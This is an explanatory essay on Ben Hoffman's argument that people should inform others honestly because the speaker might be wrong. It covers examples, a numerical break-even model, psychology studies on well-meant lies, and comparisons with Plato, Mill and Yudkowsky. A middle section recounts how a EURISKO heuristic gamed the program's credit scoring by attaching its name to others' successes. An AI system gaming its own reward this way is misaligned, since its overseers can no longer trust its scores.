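# The humility argument for honesty: Ben Hoffman on informing people when you might be wrong

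## What is the humility argument for honesty?

The humility argument for honesty is that people should tell others the truth because they might be wrong. An honest account lets the listener notice a mistake, whereas deception or pressure gets much the same result whether the advice is sound or not. Ben Hoffman made this argument in *The humility argument for honesty*, a post on his blog, Compass Rose. He published it between 1 and 3 February 2017, judging by the date of its first comment and the fact that it is the month's earliest post.

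Hoffman also writes as Benquo on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately and correct for their biases. He has said that he worked for a year at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker closely tied to it. Both organisations belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The two communities overlap a lot, and in the weeks before the post their members had been arguing about honesty within EA.

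### Deserving trust and extending it

Much of the discussion of honesty that Hoffman had in mind was about reputation, the argument being that people should be honest because it is valuable for others to trust them in future. A few weeks earlier, Hoffman had illustrated this argument in *The Quaker and the Parselmouth* with an imaginary world of two types of people. "Actors" speak in the passion of the moment, and almost nobody can rely on what they say. "Quakers" almost never lie, so two Quakers who go into business together can comfortably rely on their contract, which is a large practical advantage.

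Hoffman accepts this as an important reason to keep one's word and adds a separate one. The reputation argument is about deserving other people's trust, while the humility argument is about trusting them to do something sensible with what they learn. The difference matters most for a lie that nobody will ever discover. It doesn't harm the speaker's reputation, but it still stops the listener from correcting the speaker's mistake.

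The post is aimed at people who think good ends can justify manipulative means. Many of them are consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Persuasion tactics can look like a duty because they bring in money and attention, which are useful for doing good. Hoffman replies that this reasoning usually relies on an unstated assumption that the persuader knows better. In many cases, overriding someone's judgement makes sense only if you know better than they do. If you have no good reason to think so, you may not want the control you were trying to get.

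Hoffman contrasts honest informing with what he calls generic persuasion as ways of trying to influence a decision. Honest informing means giving the considerations on each side as one sees them, so that the listener can combine them with what they already know. The speaker can still recommend an option by explaining why the balance seems to favour it. Generic persuasion uses techniques that move people whether or not the case is sound, and it need not involve a false statement.

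Hoffman does not number his steps, but the argument comes out roughly like this:

1. The speaker may be wrong about what the listener should do.
2. The listener often knows things that the speaker does not, especially about their own circumstances and preferences.
3. The listener wants a good outcome and will use honest information to pursue it.
4. Honest informing lets the listener check the advice against what they know, so good advice wins agreement more often than bad advice does.
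5. Generic persuasion wins agreement by means that work for good and bad advice alike, so it shrinks that difference.
6. Therefore a speaker who wants the listener to choose well, and who has no strong reason to claim better judgement, should inform honestly.

The humility argument supports a conditional presumption in favor of honesty, which is much weaker than a ban on lying. But it also covers more than such a ban, because it counts against much ordinary salesmanship in which every sentence is true.

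### The patient and the friend

The first of Hoffman's two main examples is about getting advice. He had started doing chin-ups and pull-ups every day, and a few days later his neck became acutely sore. He looked up the symptoms online, and the only match he could find was neck cancer. He already had a doctor's appointment. He asks what he should have done if he had been fairly sure of the diagnosis.

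He could describe the symptoms and ask what the doctor thinks, but the doctor might mistake a real cancer for something else and leave him untreated. Or he could try to convince the doctor by wording the symptoms to fit the standard diagnostic checklists. If he really has cancer, that looks like an easy way to protect himself from a careless doctor.

In fact his muscles were sore from exercise he wasn't used to, and cancer treatment would have harmed him without helping. The checklist strategy can't catch this mistake, because its aim is to give the description that leads to a cancer diagnosis, and a determined patient can do that even with a healthy neck. Such a patient also has a motive to leave out the pull-ups, the one fact that would have explained the soreness.

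The example is slightly odd because the would-be manipulator is a layman trying to steer an expert, which makes both the folly and the argument's assumptions easy to see. The post's first commenter, writing as Aceso Under Glass, pointed out those assumptions within days. Some patients need tightly controlled drugs, such as stimulants for attention deficit disorder or opioids for pain, and may lose them if they report that they are functioning too well. Looking for a new doctor can itself seem suspicious. The commenter also described a friend's mother who had every symptom of a thyroid disorder, but whose test results fell in a range that her first doctor did not count as one. She waited months to see a more senior doctor, who said the condition was obvious and prescribed the right treatment. The humility argument has much less force in these cases because it relies on a listener who is willing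 and able to use the information well, whereas the doctor's aims differ from the patient's in the drug cases and the first doctor judged poorly in the thyroid case.

The second example reverses the roles. A friend asks Hoffman for advice about a conflict in a relationship. The solution seems obvious to him, but he worries that the friend won't act on it, either from weakness of will or from giving the downsides too much weight. So he considers making every forceful argument for the plan, keeping quiet about anything discouraging, getting the friend to commit to acting, and promising to check a few days later whether the friend has done it.

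Hoffman asks, "But what if I'm wrong?" If he has laid out the considerations honestly, his friend can spot the mistake. The friend may know a fact Hoffman hasn't been told that makes one of his key points irrelevant, or may know that a downside Hoffman thinks minor would be intolerable. Under the high-pressure plan, those objections have little chance to surface, and Hoffman's persuasiveness depends less on whether he has understood the situation.

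Hoffman writes that the pressure "destroyed information". Before the conversation, he and his friend may together know enough to choose well, since Hoffman has an outsider's view of the problem and the friend knows the relationship from inside. If he informs the friend honestly, a yes is some evidence that the plan fits, and a no suggests that something is wrong with it. If he applies enough pressure to get a yes either way, the yes is no longer evidence about the plan. He can do this without lying. Leaving out the downsides is selective reporting, meaning that he tells only the true facts that favour one conclusion, and the promise to follow up asserts no facts about the plan.

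Hoffman is right to make a comparative claim, because few persuasion techniques work equally well on a sound plan and a terrible one. A friend who hears only the upsides of a terrible plan may still balk. The defensible claim is that pressure narrows the gap between how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. How much harm this does depends on how often the speaker is right and how well the listener can tell good advice from bad.

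Hoffman had been working towards this argument for some months. He cites his earlier post on charity fundraisers that promise to match donations as another case of persuasion destroying information. In that January 2017 post, Hoffman (2017) complained that people count the gains from controlling donors' behaviour but ignore "the corresponding loss of information they would otherwise have contributed". He also objected that whoever accepts this way of dealing with others accepts their "symmetrical control over you".

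The argument leaves room for encouragement. A graduate student in Hoffman's circle was putting off an email asking her advisor which journals might suit a paper. Her friends first asked whether she had a good reason to wait. When she said no, they urged her to send it and delayed their evening out until she had. If they hadn't asked, they might have pushed her into sending unfinished work or rushing a delicate message. Their pressure did little harm because she had already told them what she knew, and they were urging her to do something she had said she wanted to do. Hoffman admits that the method doesn't scale well, since it requires asking each person individually. It also depended on her friends believing her answer. Hoffman writes that he ought to tell a friend the truth because "I trust her to want to do what's right with the information."

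### Bottlenecks, mirrored rooms and EURISKO

The post then gives a long and rather gloomy account of what manipulation does to a society. It makes three broader claims, which vary in how closely they relate to the examples above.

Hoffman argues that anyone who takes charge of other people's choices becomes a bottleneck. He returns to the example of a friend with relationship trouble and imagines being attracted to the friend. He could advise the friend to date him instead, since he can vouch for his own behaviour, but this quickly fails as a general policy because there is only one of him. Someone in that position can limit themselves to what they do especially well, or can try to extend their reach by building an institution they control.

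Hoffman's example of the institutional route is the Open Philanthropy Project. In 2016 it gave away less than its budget for the year, which it had set at 5% of its available capital. It kept the unspent money in its own implied reserve instead of adding to the reserves of the groups it funded. The organisation was hiring more people to evaluate grants, but Hoffman thought it had overlooked the simpler option of giving existing grantees extra money and letting them decide how to use it. Hoffman (2017) also gives a happier example, his mother's friend Charlie, who runs a soup kitchen and passes surplus donations on to other charities, mostly ones he knows well.

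Hoffman thinks Open Philanthropy acted as people do when they think honesty is about deserving trust and forget about extending it, though he does not accuse it of bad faith. That reading is a stretch, since holding on to money deceives nobody, and a funder might keep a reserve because it expects better opportunities later. Open Philanthropy's conduct resembles manipulation only in that the organisation kept control. A reader can reject Hoffman's criticism of it and still accept his argument about the friend.

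Hoffman next argues that if society has effective safeguards against unjustified grabs for resources, a manipulator should expect to lose. If the tactics seem to work, the safeguards are probably missing, and other people will have noticed the same opportunity. This reasoning borrows from the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in finance that easy profits rarely stay unclaimed for long. A successful manipulator should therefore expect to have been manipulated already and to be working from bad information, a situation Hoffman calls a "mirrored room".

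He offers some evidence from his own experience. Vegan advocates had told him that cage-free eggs were hardly better for hens than ordinary ones. He then learned that the egg industry, which had an interest in being left alone, had run the original studies, and that newer work showed cage-free conditions substantially improved hens' welfare. He had also accepted the common claim that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity many times over, and it had affected how he judged a presidential election. But experts consulted by the researcher Carl Shulman put the chance that a nuclear winter would end humanity at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

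Those cases make it plausible that a careful reader picks up a lot of slanted information, but they don't show that a society is either guarded against manipulation or not. Safeguards catch some manipulators and miss others, and people differ widely in skill and access, so one person's success is only modest evidence about everyone else's. If propaganda is widespread, a speaker has more reason to doubt their own view, which strengthens the case for humility. But the listener has been exposed to the same propaganda and may be less able to catch the speaker's error.

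The last of the three comes from the history of artificial intelligence. EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat, generated heuristics, or rules of thumb, for solving problems. It credited each one according to how much it had contributed to a good answer, then mutated the best to look for better ones. The heuristics could also alter other parts of the program. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic kept rising in value although it did nothing useful. Just before the program assigned credit, this heuristic searched for new concepts with high scores and added its own name to the list of heuristics to be credited for them. Lenat remarked that nothing was "wrong" with the policy except that in the long run it failed to lead to better results.

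Hoffman takes this as a picture of institutions that prosper by claiming credit. He argues that if self-promotion earns credit, one should assume it has already happened and trust reputations less. The example is an excellent illustration of how a scoring system can reward an entry that contributed nothing. But it is only one rule in one program, so we can't infer from it how many charities or newspapers work the same way.

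The core argument depends on a speaker who might be wrong, a listener who might notice, and enough shared purpose that the listener will use the information well. It doesn't depend on any of the three. The mirrored room comes closest to being relevant, because it affects how likely both parties are to be mistaken.

### "Locking in" an error, and Hoffman's later view

People sometimes paraphrase the argument as saying that deception "locks in" the speaker's errors, but Hoffman's post does not use that phrase. Apart from his remark about destroyed information, the closest he comes to the idea is a passage about nitpicking. He used to think it was antisocial to attack the minor claims in someone's argument, but now he thinks that letting errors go unchallenged "lets them propagate" and makes people's picture of the world worse.

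The gloss is useful if readers don't take it too literally. When an honest adviser is wrong, the listener may catch the error before acting on it, and that check is weaker when the adviser is a manipulator. But "locking in" suggests permanence, which the argument doesn't require. The friend who follows bad relationship advice may well discover within a week that it was bad. The phrase fits best where the technique itself makes reversal harder, as when the friend has promised to act and knows that someone will check.

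Hoffman's later post *Blatant lies are the best kind!*, which LessWrong's *Deception* page dates to 3 July 2019, is a fictional dialogue between three characters. It ranks kinds of deception and does not suggest that lying is better than telling the truth. A person who tells an outright lie still keeps the facts separate, in their own mind, from what they want others to believe, so they can say "oops, that was a lie" and repair the damage. On this view, motivated reasoning, in which people argue themselves into what they would like to be true, is worse because it confuses everyone nearby about what good reasoning looks like.

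The dialogue extends the 2017 argument, in which the main harm of pressure was losing the information that one listener could have brought to one decision. In the dialogue, the harm reaches people's general ability to tell a good argument from a bad one, which listeners need to catch anyone's mistakes. In both pieces, false statements are neither the only concern nor the main one. The dialogue does not discuss the speaker's own fallibility, so it neither defends nor revises that part of the argument.

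The dialogue has more about when to stop trusting people than Hoffman's 2017 writing, which mostly assumed the listener's good will. One character recommends watching how people react when someone questions their honesty. Responding with anger instead of curiosity is a bad sign, and so is becoming more stubborn after an honest explanation. People who try to expose the weak points in their own position and reward their critics have earned a good deal of confidence, though the character warns that all of this can be faked.

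## When does honest informing beat persuasion?

Compared with persuasion, honest informing helps when the speaker is wrong and the listener notices, but hurts when the speaker is right and the listener fails to see it. Which effect is larger depends on how often each of them is right and on what is at stake. Hoffman's *Matching-donation fundraisers can be harmfully dishonest* gives a numerical example about how much a charity should tell a donor.

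### The million-dollar donor

The charity's staff think there is a 50% chance that their programme saves a life for every $1,000 and a 50% chance that it does nothing, so they expect to spend $2,000 per life on average. A donor has $1 million to give, and the donor's next best option saves a life for $4,000. Because charities sometimes mislead people, the donor assumes the programme is half as effective as the staff estimate, which also works out to $4,000 per life. The two options look equally good, so the donor splits the money evenly. By the staff's estimate, this saves 250 lives through their programme and 125 through the alternative, or 375 in total.

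Now suppose the staff disclose enough detail for the donor to judge the programme. Hoffman assumes that the donor then picks the better option 75% of the time and gives it the whole million. If the programme works, the right choice saves 1,000 lives and the wrong one 250. If it doesn't, the right choice saves 250 and the wrong one none. The expected total is:

0.5 × (0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 250) + 0.5 × (0.75 × 250 + 0.25 × 0) = 500 lives

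The charity's expected income stays the same, since it has swapped a guaranteed $500,000 for a 50% chance of $1 million. It saves the extra 125 lives because it gets the money mostly when the programme works. Hoffman compares this with hedge funds, where a manager who shares in the profits but not the losses can gain from bets that are bad for clients. A charity that cares only about results can take a similar risk for good ends, because it loses nothing by failing to raise money for a useless programme.

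But a half-convinced donor is a weak comparison, since a manipulator hopes to get the whole million. Hoffman does not compare honesty with full persuasion; the calculations from here on extend his example. If fundraisers can get the whole million whether or not the programme works, they save 1,000 lives half the time and none the other half, which also averages 500. So at 75% listener accuracy, honesty only matches successful persuasion, and with a slightly less accurate listener it does worse.

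The tie also depends on persuasion always working. If it works 80% of the time and the donor otherwise funds the alternative, it saves 450 lives, and honest informing saves as many if the listener is right 65% of the time. Persuasion does even worse if the alternative's fundraisers are just as persuasive. Each side then has an even chance of getting the million, and the expected total is back to 375.

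### The break-even point

Let *q* be the speaker's confidence that the programme works, *V* its value if it does, *A* the value of the alternative, and *p* the listener accuracy. A failed programme is worth nothing. Persuasion that always succeeds is then worth *qV*, while honest informing is worth *q*[*pV* + (1 − *p*)*A*] + (1 − *q*)*pA*. Honest informing does better when:

*p* > *q*(*V* − *A*) / [*q*(*V* − *A*) + (1 − *q*)*A*]

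The term *q*(*V* − *A*) reflects the loss when a listener turns down a good programme, and (1 − *q*)*A* the gain when a listener turns down a bad one. With Hoffman's values of 1,000 and 250 lives, the threshold at which informing beats persuasion rises quickly with the speaker's confidence.

| Speaker's confidence that the programme works | Expected lives saved by successful persuasion | Listener accuracy that honesty must exceed |
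|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 56% |
| 50% | 500 | 75% |
| 90% | 900 | 96% |

If *V* is exactly twice *A*, honest informing beats persuasion whenever the listener is more likely to be right than the speaker. With Hoffman's numbers, the listener must do better than that, because rejecting a working programme loses 750 lives, while funding a useless one loses only 250.

Multiplying both *V* and *A* by ten doesn't change the bar, so high stakes alone are no reason to manipulate. Hoffman says something similar at the end of the matching post, where he writes that people should override their moral inhibitions only when they have a specific reason to expect unusually small downsides, "not because it's really important this time".

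The ratio between the options does matter. If the alternative is worthless, a failed programme wastes nothing and successful persuasion can't do worse than honesty. If a failed plan does harm, honesty needs less accuracy to beat persuasion. Suppose the useless programme would kill 250 people instead of saving none. At 50% confidence, the required accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. Hoffman's sore neck is an example, because treatment for a cancer he didn't have would have hurt him.

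The weakness of this calculation is that the speaker has to estimate *q*. Suppose a fundraiser is 90% sure of programmes that in fact work half the time, and the donor is right 85% of the time. By the fundraiser's estimate, persuasion saves 900 lives and honesty 820, so persuasion looks like the responsible choice. In reality, persuasion saves 500 and honesty 550. The fundraiser thinks the donor must be right more than 96% of the time for honesty to save more lives, when the true threshold is 75%. Overconfident speakers therefore underestimate the value of honesty, and they can't tell that they are doing so.

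The speaker's estimate of the listener may be wrong too, and the two errors are likely to go together. Someone who is sure of a plan tends to read disagreement as poor judgement, and so underrates listeners who have spotted a problem. But a speaker who is too modest, or who thinks too highly of the audience, may inform people who then choose badly. This arithmetic also gives a well-calibrated expert who is 90% sure no reason to be honest with an ordinary listener, so the expert would need some other reason, such as reputation.

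Hoffman points out that a donor who understands the plan may correct a mistake in it before anyone spends the money. The model leaves out this benefit of honesty because its donor can only accept or reject the programme.

### Bad judges, opponents and people in a hurry

Some listeners judge badly however much they know, such as the first doctor in the thyroid case that Aceso Under Glass described in a comment on Hoffman's 2017 post. The commenter added that some patients can't simply change doctors, for example because they depend on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people.

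A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose two donors are each right 75% of the time. The trusting one recognises 90% of working programmes and 60% of useless ones, while the sceptical one recognises 60% of working programmes and 90% of useless ones. With Hoffman's numbers, honest informing saves about 538 lives with the trusting donor and 463 with the sceptic, while successful persuasion saves 500 with either. Like the sceptic, the thyroid patient's first doctor was too ready to turn down a good case.

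That is a real exception, but it's hard to know when it applies. Hoffman with his sore neck could have felt just as certain as the thyroid patient, and exaggerating symptoms might have worked equally well for both. Looking for a better listener, as the thyroid patient did, keeps the check on the patient's own errors that exaggeration removes. But it can be slow, and it isn't an option for someone with nobody else to ask.

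Speakers can also help listeners judge more accurately. Hoffman advises charities to set out their premises clearly enough for donors to find any mistakes. He also suggests writing a funding pitch that helps people who already want to support that kind of work recognise it, rather than one meant to appeal to everyone.

Honest informing can fail when interests are opposed, because a competent listener may use the truth against the speaker. In Aceso Under Glass's controlled-drug cases, the doctor may understand the patient's report perfectly and stop the prescription because of it. Judged by the patient's goals, the listener's accuracy is then very low, and more explanation won't raise it. Hoffman says that shared goals and goals that set people against each other call for different methods.

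Lying may still be wrong even when this argument for honesty doesn't apply. The patient could decline to volunteer something, or could argue openly against the rule. Interests are also seldom wholly opposed. For example, a doctor who limits opioids and a patient in pain both want to avoid addiction. And a speaker who wants to manipulate someone will be tempted to classify that person as an opponent.

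Weakness of will leaves the listener's judgement intact but stops them acting on it. Hoffman recommends asking about objections first and encouraging afterwards, as his friends did with the graduate student. Pressure that comes after the objections can help people follow through without keeping them from raising one. The order matters more than the amount of pressure. The method works less well when people don't know why they are hesitating.

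Urgency is easier to fit into the arithmetic. Suppose the time spent explaining the programme reduces the donation's effect by 10%. With a listener who is right 75% of the time, honest informing now saves 450 lives, compared with 500 for instant persuasion, and the accuracy needed to break even rises to 86%. Real emergencies can push it higher still. But someone who shouts "stop" at a person stepping in front of a car isn't deceiving anyone, and can explain afterwards. Most urgent messages can be both short and honest. Haste also gives speakers less time to check their own view, which should lower their confidence. If a cause will stay urgent for years, there is plenty of time to explain it.

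### Experiments on well-meant lies

Psychologists have studied how people react to lies told for their benefit, which bears on whether a manipulator can expect thanks. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 participants. It defines a paternalistic lie as one meant to help but dependent on the liar's assumptions about what is good for the other person. Lupoli's dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), reprints the article in full.

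In most of the studies, participants received a message about a coin flip from a "Sender" played by a computer, then guessed how the coin had landed. A correct guess won one prize and an incorrect guess won another, but only the Sender knew what the prizes were, and the Sender earned nothing either way. An honest message therefore steered the participant to one prize and a lie to the other. Afterwards the researchers revealed everything.

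In the first study, with 192 participants, some people faced two gambles that a pilot group had found equally attractive, a 50% chance of $1 or a 25% chance of $2.25. They rated the Sender's moral character at 4.94 out of 7 after an honest message and 3.62 after a lie. Other participants clearly benefited from the lie, which earned them two lottery tickets instead of one. They rated liars at 4.54 and truth-tellers at 3.99, a difference just short of statistical significance.

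People resented being lied to even when they got the result they wanted. Lupoli and colleagues asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Those who got their preferred prize were happier with it than those who didn't, but being lied to lowered satisfaction about equally in both groups. In another study, 528 people could take money from the Sender's possible $10 bonus. They took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers. When a note explained that the Sender had been trying to get them the outcome they would want, they thought better of the liar's character but punished the liar just as much.

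These results show how people regard such lies, but they provide little evidence of how well liars judge other people's interests, because a computer sent the messages at random. Lupoli describes a pilot in which 148 real people played the Sender. The 44 who lied tended to agree that they had chosen what was best for the other player, but this only suggests that they meant well. The honest Senders also didn't do what Hoffman recommends. They reported the coin flip truthfully but could not describe the prizes, so participants could not use what they knew about their own preferences.

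In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues examined whether people admire someone who tells the truth without first finding out whether it will help or hurt. In their first study, 199 participants read about an employee in an ill-fitting suit who asks a colleague for an opinion just before a presentation. When participants knew that the employee had nothing else to wear, 55% thought it more ethical to lie. When they knew that the employee could change, 78% favoured the truth. Among participants who didn't know either way, 58% said the colleague should simply tell the truth, and 29% said the colleague should first find out whether the employee could change.

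The researchers suspected that people value unconditional honesty because it rules out harmful lies. They tested this with a game in which a player reports a coin flip and the report earns or costs someone else money. In a study with 450 participants, players who told the truth without looking at the payoffs scored 5.48 out of 7 for morality, against 4.68 for players who looked. Observers put the chance that a player who looked would tell a harmful lie at 24.7%. When the researchers had other people play the game, 78 learned that the truth would help, and only 1 of them (1.3%) lied anyway. Of the 76 who learned that the truth would hurt, 34 told a helpful lie.

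A later study with 770 participants supported the explanation. When players who looked at the payoffs committed in advance to whichever report would help, observers rated them as highly as unconditionally honest players. Across 13 studies, the average preference for unconditional honesty was small to medium (0.465 standard deviations).

The 1.3% figure doesn't prove that well-meaning liars can be trusted to know best. Players in the game saw in dollars exactly what a lie would do, had no personal stake in the result, and didn't need to guess what anyone wanted. Hoffman is worried about speakers who do have to guess. Observers' approval isn't direct evidence for his argument either, because people can admire honesty even where it leads to worse choices. Jensen and colleagues also note that real conversations allow mixtures of tact, questions and candour that their experiments kept apart.

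Some earlier research they cite on feedback and other difficult conversations is more relevant. It found that people tended to underestimate the benefits of telling the truth and overestimate the harm. A speaker who makes that mistake will set listener accuracy too low in the break-even calculation, and will choose persuasion in some cases where honesty would have done better. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to give speakers advice that is sometimes wrong and give listeners relevant facts that the speakers don't have, then compare listeners' choices after honest informing with their choices under pressure.

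## How does it differ from other arguments against lying for a good cause?

Many arguments against lying for a good cause are weaker if nobody will ever discover the lie, and many apply only to false statements. Hoffman's argument also applies to undiscovered lies and selective reporting, since either can hide the speaker's mistake from the listener.

### Plato, Sidgwick and Mill

The best-known defence of lying for the public good is Plato's. In Book 3 of *The Republic*, Socrates compares lies to medicines, which only physicians should handle. The rulers of a city may lie to its enemies or its citizens for the public good, but nobody may lie to the rulers. Socrates thinks lying to them would be even worse than a patient deceiving a doctor about an illness, or a sailor failing to tell the captain how things are going on board.

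Plato saw that people in charge decide badly when others mislead them, but he assumed that honest information only needs to go from subjects to rulers. His noble lie, a deception meant to benefit the deceived or the public, is a myth in which a god mixes gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. McDavid (2025) explains in *The Noble Lie* that only rulers may tell this lie because, as philosophers, they love the truth and can use falsehood for good ends. According to the humility argument, loving the truth is not enough, because a philosopher who loves it can still put someone in the wrong class. Under the myth, rulers must promote a golden child born to farmers, but they alone judge who is golden, and a farmer who believes the myth has less reason to object.

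Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian (a consequentialist who aims at the greatest total happiness), reached a more uneasy conclusion in *Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that utilitarians can condemn lies because they harm the people they mislead and because they weaken confidence in what others say, but both reasons can fail. For example, it may be best to mislead someone who asks how a person voted in a secret ballot, and if everyone learns to distrust such answers, the ballot becomes more secret.

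Sidgwick also argued that it could be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He even thought the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". So he could approve of an undiscovered lie and a good deal of selective teaching, though he expected the justified cases to be rare.

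Sidgwick did acknowledge that concealment has drawbacks, since other people's disapproval can't restrain acts they don't know about, and hiding things usually weakens a person's habit of telling the truth. The point about disapproval is close to the humility argument, but it relies on critics to restrain bad conduct, while Hoffman relies on listeners to supply a fact the speaker lacks. Sidgwick also feared that ordinary people would get bad results from utilitarianism's vague and complicated calculations. He worried less about the enlightened few, though they can get the calculations wrong too.

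The closest precursor to the humility argument is John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, because the opinion may be true and the silencer has settled the question for everyone else. Mill considered the objection that people have to act on their best judgement even though they might be wrong. He replied that relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop anyone refuting it. On this reasoning, hiding the censorship perfectly would make it worse. Hoffman opens his post with a similar idea, the folk singer Pete Seeger's faith that people who hear many kinds of songs will decide which are good.

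Mill wrote mainly about whether to stop other people from speaking, while Hoffman writes about how to speak oneself. The difference matters for selective reporting. Mill disapproved of suppressing facts, but he expected truth to emerge from debate between partisans, where opponents supply what an advocate leaves out. The friend with relationship trouble hears only one advocate, so no opponent is there to supply the missing facts.

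Hoffman also needs a weaker claim than Mill's. A censor can reply to Mill that being 90% sure is well short of infallibility and is often enough to act on. Hoffman's argument depends on whether the listener's judgement adds enough to make up for its errors, so it can fail in particular cases, as the break-even condition shows.

### Reputation and the kindly meant lie

The simplest reputation argument doesn't forbid a lie that nobody will discover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety researcher who founded LessWrong, makes a stronger version. If others can guess that someone would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they will ignore that person's word just when it matters most, even if they never catch a lie. But this argument depends on others guessing correctly, and a person can report a lot of things selectively and still keep a reputation for never stating falsehoods.

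Psychologists have also questioned whether lying always reduces trust. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, ran four studies using a coin-flip game like the one in Lupoli's later experiments. In the first, with 125 participants, the truth earned the Sender $2 and the participant nothing, while a lie earned the Sender $1.75 and the participant $1. Participants then chose whether to risk money on the Sender's generosity. They were more trusting of Senders who had lied to help them than of those who had told the truth and kept the extra 25 cents. The pattern held when people only watched someone else receive the lie, and when the lie also benefited the liar.

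Another of the experiments, with 974 participants, tested the effects of lying and motive separately. When Senders had acted generously, 69% of participants trusted them with money, compared with 25% when Senders had acted selfishly and 47% when participants didn't know what the Sender had done. Whether a generous Sender had lied or told the truth made no significant difference.

These results weaken the reputation argument, which predicts that people who learn of a lie will trust the liar less. They don't weaken the humility argument, because the Sender knew exactly what each report would pay and so could not be wrong about what would help. The participant knew nothing that could improve the choice. Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge that motives and results are harder to judge in ordinary life.

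Their last study, with 457 participants, still supports part of the reputation argument. Participants learned that a partner had either lied in four earlier rounds, each time raising someone's payment from 25 cents to $1, or told the truth every time. In a game that depended on the partner's generosity, 57% trusted the liar with money and 40% trusted the truth-teller. In a different game, the partner told participants whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money. Participants who relied on the message earned $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, while those who checked it were guaranteed $1. Only 37% relied on the liar, compared with 57% who relied on the truth-teller. Kind lies improved the partner's reputation for goodwill but damaged the reputation for accuracy that an adviser most needs.

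### Distrusting one's own reasons

Yudkowsky has another argument that, like Hoffman's, starts from the speaker's fallibility. In *Protected From Myself* (2008), he asks why his ethics have helped him so much when the universe isn't set up to reward virtue. Part of his answer is that honesty is simple, whereas a liar has to remember which story each group has heard and invent new lies when plans change. More generally, he thinks people should distrust their own reasons for breaking ethical rules. This also counts against lies that are never discovered, since "nobody will ever know" is the sort of reasoning he distrusts.

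For Yudkowsky, the protection comes from a rule that the speaker keeps, so it can work even when the listener is a poor judge, as the thyroid patient's first doctor was. But it extends only to what the rule forbids. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky describes his own default of never saying anything literally false, which he calls the wizard's code. He had never recommended it to others, partly because answering "How are you?" truthfully on a bad day takes quick thinking. It also can't be the only rule for anyone who would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in the attic.

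Yudkowsky's alternative is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to be completely honest when someone asks which hypothetical situations would make one lie. He would lie to protect a fugitive marijuana seller, for example, but if he had been on a secret date, he would decline to say where he had been. Speakers must be willing to defend each kind of lie in public, so secrecy alone can't justify one.

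The rule gives much less guidance on selective reporting. Yudkowsky himself cites seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Zack Davis made this gap his main objection in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases* (2019). He borrowed the idea from AI alignment that if a rule blocks one harmful strategy but the system's goal stays the same, the system will tend to find the nearest strategy the rule allows. Likewise, someone with a strong motive to mislead who refuses to lie may become very good at misleading with true sentences.

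Davis's example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a state science institute wants to discredit an excellent new alloy. Its statement warns that a crack may appear after heavy use and that an unknown reaction "cannot be entirely discounted". Davis imagines a young scientist drafting this statement and conscientiously confirming that each sentence is literally true.

Davis grants that a ban on lying still restrains an enemy, who could do more harm by making things up, and he admits that he has no better theory of honesty. The humility argument supplies part of one, a test of whether listeners could use what they hear to find the speaker's mistake. The institute fails this test because it has told listeners nothing definite enough to check. But the argument can persuade only speakers who want their listeners to choose well, and the institute's leaders don't want that.

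In *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (November 2025), LessWrong user GradientDissenter describes trying to live by Yudkowsky's rule. On about four occasions, the policy clearly made someone take the writer's word more seriously. Almost nobody asked when the writer would lie. The biggest gain was noticing and mostly dropping habitual small lies, such as pretending not to have seen a television show. The writer would pay less than $1,000 for all the known benefits.

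The writer felt held back by other people's doubts about their competence, knowledge and calibration, but never by doubts about their honesty. This is one person's experience, mostly among people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it fits the humility argument well. If listeners suspect that a speaker is sincerely wrong, a reputation for sincerity doesn't help much, but reasons they can check might.

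Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, came very close to Hoffman's argument. His essay *Why Honesty is a Good Policy* gives altruists eleven reasons to be honest, many of them about credibility. He even doubts that a liar can count on never being found out, since someone could one day use a reliable lie detector to ask about lies told long ago.

Tomasik also argues that honesty guards against overconfidence. Suppose an altruist wants to lie about the case for a policy because he thinks most people oppose it out of bias. Tomasik replies that they may have a good reason to hesitate, and that the altruist should perhaps welcome their opposition as a guard rail. He also warns against leaving out crucial information, and like Hoffman he makes exceptions where people's values conflict. In his example, the public helps mainly by resisting a bad policy and exposing weak arguments. Hoffman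 puts more weight on private facts, such as a downside that only the friend knows would be intolerable.

According to *Brian Tomasik on personal effectiveness*, a collection of summaries, Tomasik first published the essay on 7 September 2013, more than three years before Hoffman's post. But he last made a substantial change on 12 September 2018, so these dates don't show whether the warning about overconfidence also came before Hoffman's post.

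### Deep honesty and expected misinformation

In 2024, three anonymous writers on LessWrong recommended what they called deep honesty, which means explaining what you believe and letting listeners decide how to react. They contrasted it with shallow honesty, which means avoiding false statements but still allows a speaker to choose true ones to produce a particular reaction. Their main reason is Hoffman's, that listeners can combine what the speaker tells them with information the speaker lacks. This reason applies equally to selective reporting and to lies that nobody will discover.

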